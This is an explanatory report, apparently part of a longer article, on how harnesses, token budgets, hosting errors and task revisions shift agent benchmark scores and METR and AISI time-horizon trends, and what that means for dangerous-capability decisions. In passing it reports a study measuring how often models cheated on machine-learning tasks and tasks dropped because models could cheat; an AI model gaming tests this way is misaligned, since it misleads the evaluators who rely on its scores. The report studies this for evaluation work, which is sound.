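That 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, which mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. If the crashed runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The harnesses also had different tools. The simple loop had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on a set of materials-science problems when it lost access to its tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning harnesses may have made up for some of the reasoning that the models would normally do.

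Two studies of coding found much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But with only 50 tasks, a real gap of several points would be hard to detect.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, leaving 642, and ran three open models in three harnesses. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between its best and worst harness, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. They calculated that the task explained 32% of the variance in the results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

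### What "0.3% of the variance" means

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two models attempt a large set of tasks in two harnesses, with these invented success rates.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57 | 45 | 51 |
| Model B | 47 | 51 | 49 |
| Average | 52 | 48 | 50 |

The models' averages are 1 point above and below the overall mean of 50, so the model contributes 1² = 1 to the variance. The harnesses' averages are 2 points above and below it, so the harness contributes 2² = 4. If the two effects only added together, model A would score 50 + 1 + 2 = 53 in harness X. It scores 57, which is 4 points more, and the other three scores also differ by 4 points from the sums of their effects. The interaction therefore contributes 4² = 16. The total variance is 21, of which the model accounts for 5%, the harness for 19% and the interaction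 for 76%.

Dan and colleagues instead divided up the variance of individual attempts. Each attempt scores 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the example, half the attempts succeed, so every attempt is 50 points from the mean and the variance is 50² = 2,500. The model now explains 1/2,500 of the total, or 0.04%, the harness explains 0.16% and the interaction 0.64%. The rest comes from differences between tasks and from luck. Yet model A leads by 10 points in harness X and trails by 6 in harness Y, so which model looks better depends on the harness.

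Even a very large gap in success rates explains little of the variance between attempts. If half of Opus's attempts had a 56% chance of success and the other half an 84% chance, that 28-point difference would explain only about 9% of the variance.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the interaction between model and harness explained another 0.36% of the variation in scores. If we leave out the variation due to tasks and luck, the model accounts for about 80% of what remains, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

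*MedicalHarness* ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and averaged scores over tasks before dividing up the variance. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. Much of the fortyfold difference between the harness's 12% here and the 0.3% comes from the choice of total variance that each is a share of.

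### Which models and harnesses are included

The shares also depend on which models the researchers include. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of the models, and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. Applying the calculation above to the paper's average scores gives these shares.

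| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Qwen scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, but at least 58 in the other five harnesses. Without Qwen, the share of score variation due to the interaction between model and harness falls by more than half. Gemma is then the only weak model left, and it accounts for most of the variation between models. With Gemma also removed, the remaining eight models average between about 66 and 71, so the model's share drops to 31%.

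Yao and colleagues ran each combination once per task, so the interaction column includes some luck. Even so, the table shows why no single percentage can describe how much harnesses matter. When a study compares a strong model with a weak one, the model accounts for most of the variation in scores. The harness accounts for a larger share among models of similar strength, which buyers are most likely to compare, even if its effect in points is the same.

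The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. In the last row of the table, about three quarters of the harness's share comes from Nanobot, which had the lowest average score. The measured effect would be smaller if the comparison included only good harnesses, and adding a poor enough one could make it almost arbitrarily large.

### When the ranking changes

A harness that adds 10 points to every model has a large effect on scores and none on the ranking. The ranking changes only if some models gain more than others. Hardy and colleagues, whose reliability formula appeared earlier, built a measure of agreement on this distinction. It estimates how far two harnesses would rank the same models alike, on a scale from 0 to 1. With enough tasks, it comes down to

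agreement = M / (M + MH)

M again stands for lasting differences between models, and MH for how well particular models suit particular harnesses. The formula doesn't include the average effect of a harness.

Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. This range explains much of the disagreement between the studies, since a researcher who used CORE-Bench Hard would conclude that harnesses hardly affect rankings, while one who used Online-Mind2Web would conclude that they affect rankings a lot. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.00 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard, but the intervals don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ.

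Hardy and colleagues also found that harnesses often change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score much, so two harnesses with the same average score can suit different work.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of leading models changing rank. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems.

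| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands, which may be luck because Li and colleagues counted one run per task. GPT-6 leads by 19 tasks in Pi, too many to attribute to luck. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gap between the models depends heavily on the harness, but weaker evidence that Claude is really better in OpenHands.

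On some tests, changing the harness doesn't change how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on 36 AI research tasks. The three models finished in the same order in Claude Code, in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenCode, a harness that works with any company's models. When only the best of three attempts at each task counted, no model's score varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses. Averages over the three attempts varied slightly more, especially for Kimi, whose results were less consistent in Claude Code.

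### Why a model does badly in a particular harness

Many of the largest gaps come from practical failures that have little to do with how well the model reasons. Li and colleagues traced one to a missing time limit. Kimi K3 had to move text in an image and wrote a script that left the image editor waiting for input. The Pi harness has no default time limit for commands, so the run hung until its 40 minutes were up. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after five minutes and returned an error. Kimi then worked out what was wrong, found that the script had already saved the image, and finished the task.

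This helps explain why Pi suited GPT-6, which set its own time limits on more than half of its commands there. Kimi also had trouble in OpenHands, which ends a run when the agent keeps repeating a failed action. That rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly sent an editing command without the text to insert.

A poor match between model and harness can greatly lower an agent's score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran Kimi K2.7 four times on each of 45 software-repair tasks. It averaged 48.9% in OpenCode and 10.6% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. But Codex CLI was Kimi's best harness on a test of long-term planning, with 54.0% against 34.3% for the next best, so it isn't a bad harness for Kimi in general. In the repair runs with Codex CLI, Kimi finished properly and handed over a usable result less often than the averages for Kimi and Codex CLI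 would predict.

*MedicalHarness* separated failures to answer from wrong answers for ten combinations of model and task type, using two types of task that require a written answer. In eight of the combinations, scores on questions that the model had answered in every harness differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points.

Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a calculation should treat these failures as faults in the test. But for a hospital choosing an agent whose harness it can't change, a missing answer is as useless as a wrong one.

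If the harness performs every critical part of the task, the model hardly affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 under such a harness, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but later rejected this. Among Anthropic's models, the prediction held on GAIA's easier questions once Starace excluded the crashed runs. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku (the smallest model), 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus (the strongest). On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus depended on the harness at least as much as the others.

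Yao and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Among their ten models, those with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76. But part of this correlation follows from using average scores to measure strength, because low scores with a few badly matched harnesses both lower a model's average and increase its variation. Qwen, for example, averages 52.8 over all seven harnesses but 61.9 without Goose and Nanobot. The correlation was still −0.67 without Qwen, but the same problem affects the other models to a lesser degree.

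How much the harness changes a score probably depends more on the difficulty of the tasks than on the strength of the model. If a model solves nearly every task, or almost none, a different harness can't change its score much. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 3% and 10% on Terminal-Bench 4 in all four harnesses, while the score of Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, varied by 27 points. Most of the scores in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were above 95%, which is another reason the harness had little effect there. Inkling had more room to improve than the other two models, and its score varied the most.

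### Claude Code and Codex against simple harnesses

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether the companies' models do much better in them than in ReAct and Triframe, the simple research harnesses it usually uses to measure time horizons. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest several possible actions and rate them before one is carried out. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

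To allow for chance, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million per task, in case it had been running out, but the result barely changed.

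The test is stronger evidence against a dramatic advantage than against a moderate one. METR's connection to the two products was still imperfect, and it used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had trained for Codex. METR doubted that the Codex version would more than double the time horizon, but the improvement could still be sizable. On the other hand, early results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was probably compared with the stronger of METR's two harnesses.

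Some users find the result hard to believe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, argued that AI coding had improved dramatically between April and December 2025, and that much of the change came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models. It concluded that METR's chart had underestimated the best systems since May 2025. The post originally accused METR of never testing the two products. It now carries a correction, after a reader pointed out the February test, but one of its writers still called the finding "really surprising".

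METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its test agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Features that help a person steer an agent could save programmers a lot of time without raising a score on METR's tasks, so the users and METR may both be right.

However, the users' experience is weak evidence about the harness by itself. The post dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code. Anyone who adopted both at once couldn't have known which one caused the improvement.

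Li and colleagues' results for newer models mostly support METR. Codex was not GPT-6's best harness on any of their three sets of tasks. Claude Code was Claude Opus 5's best on two of them, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, and trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on the third. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, studied behavior instead of ability. They moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their developers' harnesses to OpenCode and measured how often the models cheated on machine-learning tasks. GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose by 4.7 points and Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2 points, but chance could explain either change.

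### Errors from the company that hosts the model

Some of an apparent harness effect can come from the connection to the model. Epoch AI ran popular open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, with everything else unchanged, and every model's scores differed between hosts. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and Epoch AI counted each refusal as a failure if three retries didn't help. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same there at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also had more trouble with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with older models, which is a problem because people most want scores for a model when it is new.

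The choice of interface seems to make much less difference for OpenAI's models than the 23 points MiniMax reported. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI says its newer interface improves performance on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

Faults such as connection errors and crashes can distort a comparison of harnesses when one harness handles them better than another. On Terminal-Bench 4, connection errors cut off 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs in Pi. Li and colleagues scored those runs as failures and blamed the harness for not recovering. That is reasonable for someone choosing a complete system, but with a better connection, Pi might have scored much higher with the same model. In Starace's experiment, by contrast, crashes hid part of the more elaborate harnesses' advantage.

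### Similar scores at very different costs

Harnesses that produce similar scores can use very different amounts of computation. In Vats and Golev's experiment, one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but scored only 1.5 points lower in Pi. Harnesses that cost more to run don't reliably score higher. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 scored 60.3% in Pi at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

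A harness that uses more tokens can score lower when testers set a token budget. If one harness needs twice as many tokens as another for the same work, a tight budget will stop it on tasks that the other can finish.

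## Whether the measured speed of progress depends on the test settings

If a change to the token budget or the harness helps newer models more than older ones, models will seem to be improving faster. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both found steeper trends after changing their tests, and they published enough detail to trace some of the causes.

### From test results to a doubling time

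METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Once it knows how long the tasks take people, it has the model attempt each one several times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. METR uses this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for a chance of 80% gives

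80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has an h of two hours and a β of 0.6. It should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 60% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50% time horizon.

METR fits each model's curve separately, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that these fits don't use release dates. METR then plots the time horizons against release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and draws a straight line through the leading models. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by one doubling.

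In January 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in about 32 months, which is one doubling about every five months. METR's trend line has a doubling time of 4.3 months because it also includes the models in between.

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. To change the slope much, an error has to affect older and newer models differently. One such error would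 occur if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

### METR's revision in January 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring had errors. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

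After METR revised its 50% time horizons, its estimate of their doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
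| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The trend became steeper because the estimates for the oldest models in the table fell and those for the newest rose, although the models had not changed.

Much of the apparent speed-up came from new, lower estimates for old models. On the old figures, Opus 4.5 was 5.7 doublings ahead of the first GPT-4, a model from 2023, and on the new ones it is 6.5 ahead. About four fifths of that increase comes from GPT-4's lower estimate. METR's full calculation includes more models, and the rise in GPT-5's estimate also affects it.

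Nguyen and Fithian's analysis may explain why the GPT-4 estimates changed so much. They used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Both versions of GPT-4 fall within that range, where a small change in measured ability can change a model's time horizon a lot. For the same reason, each doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

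METR's figure for the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not re-tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old estimates for the start of the trend line. That period included about a dozen doublings, so even cutting the earliest models' estimates by 35% would have shortened the doubling time by only about 5%.

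METR thought the new tasks in its revision probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measured a slightly different trend. It didn't claim to have discovered that AI had sped up. Some readers took the change more literally. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* told people who follow AI that the most relevant news was that METR's "estimates of AI progress have gotten a lot faster". That is correct about the estimates, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the models had improved faster since METR's previous estimate.

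### New tasks or new software

METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and ran three of those on the new tasks in both as well. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
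| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

METR concluded that the software was responsible for a relatively small share of the changes. This looks right for o3, whose time horizon rose by 27%, from 94 minutes to 119. The change in tasks accounts for most or all of that rise, whichever change is made first. If the tasks change first, they raise the time horizon by 23% and the software then raises it by another 3%. If the software changes first, it lowers the time horizon by 17% and the tasks then raise it by 53%.

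For GPT-4o, by contrast, the change in software mattered about as much as the change in tasks. Its time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 5. Whichever change is made first lowers it by about 35%, and the other lowers it by a further 17%. This split is rough because METR rounded some of the figures to whole minutes.

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old tasks in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR took this as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. Opus 4.5 scored only slightly lower in Inspect, so the gap between old and new models widened. On the same tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 31 times GPT-4o's in Vivaria and 45 times in Inspect. Both ratios have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the switch to Inspect may have contributed slightly to the steeper trend.

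The cause is clearer for the first GPT-4, which METR ran on the new tasks in the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model. The 35% drop in its estimate therefore came from the tasks and from chance, not from the switch to Inspect.

METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models that had estimates under the old method. Some of the rest were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to how the harness lets a model use tools. METR left out others because they were far from the best at release and unlikely to affect the trend. The two doubling times since 2023 therefore come from overlapping but different sets of models.

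The new tasks improve the measurement of strong models. METR now has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In a separate note on the method's limitations, METR acknowledged that it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its figures for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

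### The correction in March

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve flatter than the data warranted.

A curve that is too flat makes a strong model's time horizon too long and a weak model's too short. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so its curve drops to 50% only near the longest ones, and if the curve is too flat, it reaches that point too late. A weak model fails most of the tasks, and a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too short a task length. The mistake therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models.

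Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling. If it applied to the newest model alone, the five-month doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would lengthen by only about 5%, but the growth measured over six months at METR's rate would shrink by almost a quarter.

Better performance can also produce a lower time horizon because of the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours after the correction, although it sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell to 9 hours, because the best-fitting curve became much steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

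Other reasonable curves gave 50% time horizons up to 35% lower for recent models. The choice of tasks mattered at least as much for Opus 4.6, whose estimate dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR counted only unpublished tasks. Most of that difference came from a few public tasks about optimizing machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

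### A larger token budget and a steeper trend

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that 80% time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks depend on the token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper.

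AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore hardly affects short tasks but stops many attempts at long tasks, which only newer models have much chance of finishing. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

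The small example below shows how this changes the slope. It uses AISI's two frontier figures for the newer model. The older model is invented and is assumed to have come out a year earlier.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (invented) | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2-fold |
| Newer model | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7-fold |
| Growth in one year | 8-fold | 28-fold | |
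| Doublings in one year | 3.0 | 4.8 | |
| Doubling time | 4.0 months | 2.5 months | |

The trend is 60% steeper with the larger budget (4.8 doublings instead of 3.0) because the newer model gained more from the increase than the older one did. If the older model had also gained sevenfold, its time horizon would have risen to 105 minutes, the growth from the older model to the newer one would still have been eightfold, and the doubling time would have stayed at four months.

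Each column compares models at the same token budget, so neither doubling time is wrong. The left-hand column shows how quickly models are improving at what they can do with 2.5 million tokens, and the right-hand column shows this for 50 million. Someone planning for an attacker with plenty of money would need the right-hand figure.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. In its earlier report on these tasks, AISI said that the longest one takes a person 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeed so often that time horizons can't be calculated. The July estimates use a fitting method with a penalty, which can produce a finite answer when there are few failures. METR's correction showed that a penalty can also shift the estimates for the strongest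 models.

Results on individual tasks are more direct evidence. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under the token limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. But Mythos Preview solved all six within the limit, so a task's length is only a rough guide to how many tokens it needs.

Extra tokens don't help on every kind of task. On HealthBench, a medical test, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Even in programming, they can stop helping, as METR found when it raised Claude Code's limit.

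### The institute's earlier revision

AISI's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI called this an acceleration, but some of the drop may have come from how it calculated the estimates.

The newer estimate covers only models released since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. AISI doesn't give a starting date for the 8-month estimate. If it started earlier, the two estimates cover different periods, and part of the revision comes from leaving out slower years. METR's estimate depends on the starting date. With the same tasks and software, its doubling time is 131 days when the trend line starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024.

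AISI also doesn't say whether it changed its tasks, its estimates of human working time, its harness or its token limit between November and February. The required success rate can't explain the revision, because the older estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%. New models may explain much of the revision, since AISI's trend is based on only a few models and each strong release can change it.

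The 4.7-month estimate is reasonable for its own period and budget, and it was close to METR's figure for software. The drop from 8 months is weaker evidence that progress sped up. To show that, AISI would need to fit the earlier and later periods with the same tasks, budget and method.

### Fixed settings or updated ones

AISI's fixed token limit and simple harness keep its results comparable over time, but they understate what new models can do, probably by more with each generation. Epoch AI instead changed its settings for SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair. On February 12, 2026, it upgraded its harness, task environments and token limits all at once, and scores rose significantly.

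Epoch AI re-ran key models with the new settings and started a new series, version 2.0.0. Its default chart leaves out all earlier results. If it had used the new settings only for new models, the chart would have shown a jump in February that came partly from the upgrade. Because three things changed together, we can't tell from the higher scores which of them helped most.

In the example with two token budgets, a tester who gave the new model 50 million tokens but kept the old model's result at 2.5 million would compare a time horizon of 14 hours with one of 15 minutes. That 56-fold rise in a year implies a doubling time of 2.1 months, shorter than the correct figure for either budget. This would be post hoc relabeling applied to a trend, because it would credit the models with a gain that came partly from the larger budget.

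METR adjusts the harness to each model and checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. If this works equally well for every model, METR's trend compares models near their best. But testers can get better at finding good settings over the years, and part of that improvement would then look like progress in the models.

The cost of a test can change even when its token limit is fixed. AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, more users can afford large budgets. Tracking what a model can do for $10 would therefore require raising the token limit as prices fall. The resulting trend would combine better models with lower prices, but that may be the right measure for forecasting what people can afford to do with AI.

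### Repairing a broken series

The most reliable fix is to rerun the old models with the new settings, which makes every result comparable and lets the old models benefit from whatever the testers have learned. But each evaluation takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. At that rate, testing the 19 models that METR left out in January one after another would take at least 19 to 38 weeks. Models that their developers have withdrawn can't be retested.

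Some old models also can't use a modern setup. GPT-3 did not learn to call tools the way current models do, so METR would have to build a different harness for it. The comparison would then depend on how well METR built that harness.

A repair that requires fewer runs is to test a few models in both the old and new setups and use the difference to convert the remaining scores. METR's paired runs are a good start, and they showed that the new tasks mattered more than the new software for some models. But converting scores works only if the change affects all models similarly. METR's revision lowered one estimate by 57% and raised another by 55%, so no single conversion factor would have been right for both.

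The models in the overlap should therefore cover a range of ages and abilities. METR's three models with results for all four combinations of tasks and software came out between May 2024 and April 2025. Their results can't show how the change affected GPT-4 in 2023 or GPT-5, whose estimates moved the most among the re-tested models. Testers should also change one thing at a time where they can. If Epoch AI had run even two or three models with only the new token limits, readers would know roughly how much of the rise came from those limits.

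Publishing the whole curve of success against token budget is better than choosing one limit. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports how success changes between them. A plateau suggests that the model has reached its limit in that harness, but if success is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound. Readers can also follow the trend over time at one budget or compare the trends at several.

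A tester doesn't always need separate runs for each token budget. A run that solves a task after 8 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 10 million, so one long run can supply results for every smaller budget. This is less accurate if the model knows its limit, because a model with few tokens may take a quicker approach from the start. Epoch AI's harness, for example, shows the model after every turn how many tokens it has left.

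The long runs are still expensive, and AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model's results stop improving and to predict the rest of the curve from cheaper runs. A curve of results against budget doesn't account for changes in harnesses or tasks. Testers would need another curve for each harness, and new tasks would still have to overlap with the old ones.

New tasks will probably cause the most breaks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When testers replace tasks, they can keep old and new results connected by running older models on the new tasks before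 those models are withdrawn. METR did this with the first GPT-4 and o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew them.

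## What wrong credit does to judgements about dangerous capabilities

Leading AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Many have published safety policies that set thresholds for these abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer should tighten security, add safeguards or hold the model back. Governments also use test results, for example to judge how soon attackers will gain new abilities.

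Wrong credit can mislead these decisions in either direction. If testers improve the harness or raise the token budget and then credit the higher score to the model, training will seem to be progressing faster than it is. A government might then rush to limit training, which would do nothing about the harness or token budget that raised the score. If a poor setup holds a model back and testers treat the low score as the most the model can do, the developer may release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed.

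Missing a dangerous ability is usually a worse mistake than raising a false alarm, because a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. False alarms also do harm, since officials who have acted on several may ignore the next warning.

### The same danger from different causes

Suppose a government tests AI agents on 100 simulated network attacks and treats a 50% success rate as dangerous. Last year's best score was 30%, and this year's is 60%. (These numbers are invented.) Anyone who can run the new system is equally dangerous whatever produced the extra 30 points, but the government's options depend on the cause.

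If the gain comes from a new model, only its developer has the weights. The developer can withhold the model, add safeguards before releasing it, or limit it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Attackers who use last year's model still succeed 30% of the time.

If last year's model also scores 60% in the new harness, withholding this year's model achieves little. A harness is software that people can copy in minutes, and it may improve other models too. The developer of a hosted model can still watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on an attacker's computers. The government should therefore retest older models in the new harness, starting with the open-weight ones.

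The gain may also come from the budget. Suppose last year's model succeeds 30% of the time with $10 of computation per attempt and 60% with $320. A foreign intelligence service could have paid for the larger budget last year, so the danger existed before the test showed it. Poorer attackers will get the same ability later. If the price of computation halves every six months, the $320 of computation will cost $10 in two and a half years, which gives the government some time to strengthen its defenses.

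If the testers changed the model, the harness and the budget together, the government can't tell how much each change contributed to the doubled score. It therefore doesn't know whether to talk to one developer, retest dozens of old models or watch prices.

### Setup gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put such gains on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including prompts, tools, harnesses and ways of choosing among several answers. They also included fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that changes the model's weights.

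Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, compares two amounts of training computation. C is the amount used to train a model, which is then given the technique and scored. C′ is the estimated amount needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a plain model would need five times as much training computation to match the improved score, the gain is 5. Somebody who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the developer had trained a much larger model.

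Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. This is a lower bound because they did no experiments and could compare only models that other researchers had already tested.

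| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on three kinds of test | About the same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent harness (LATS) | More than 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

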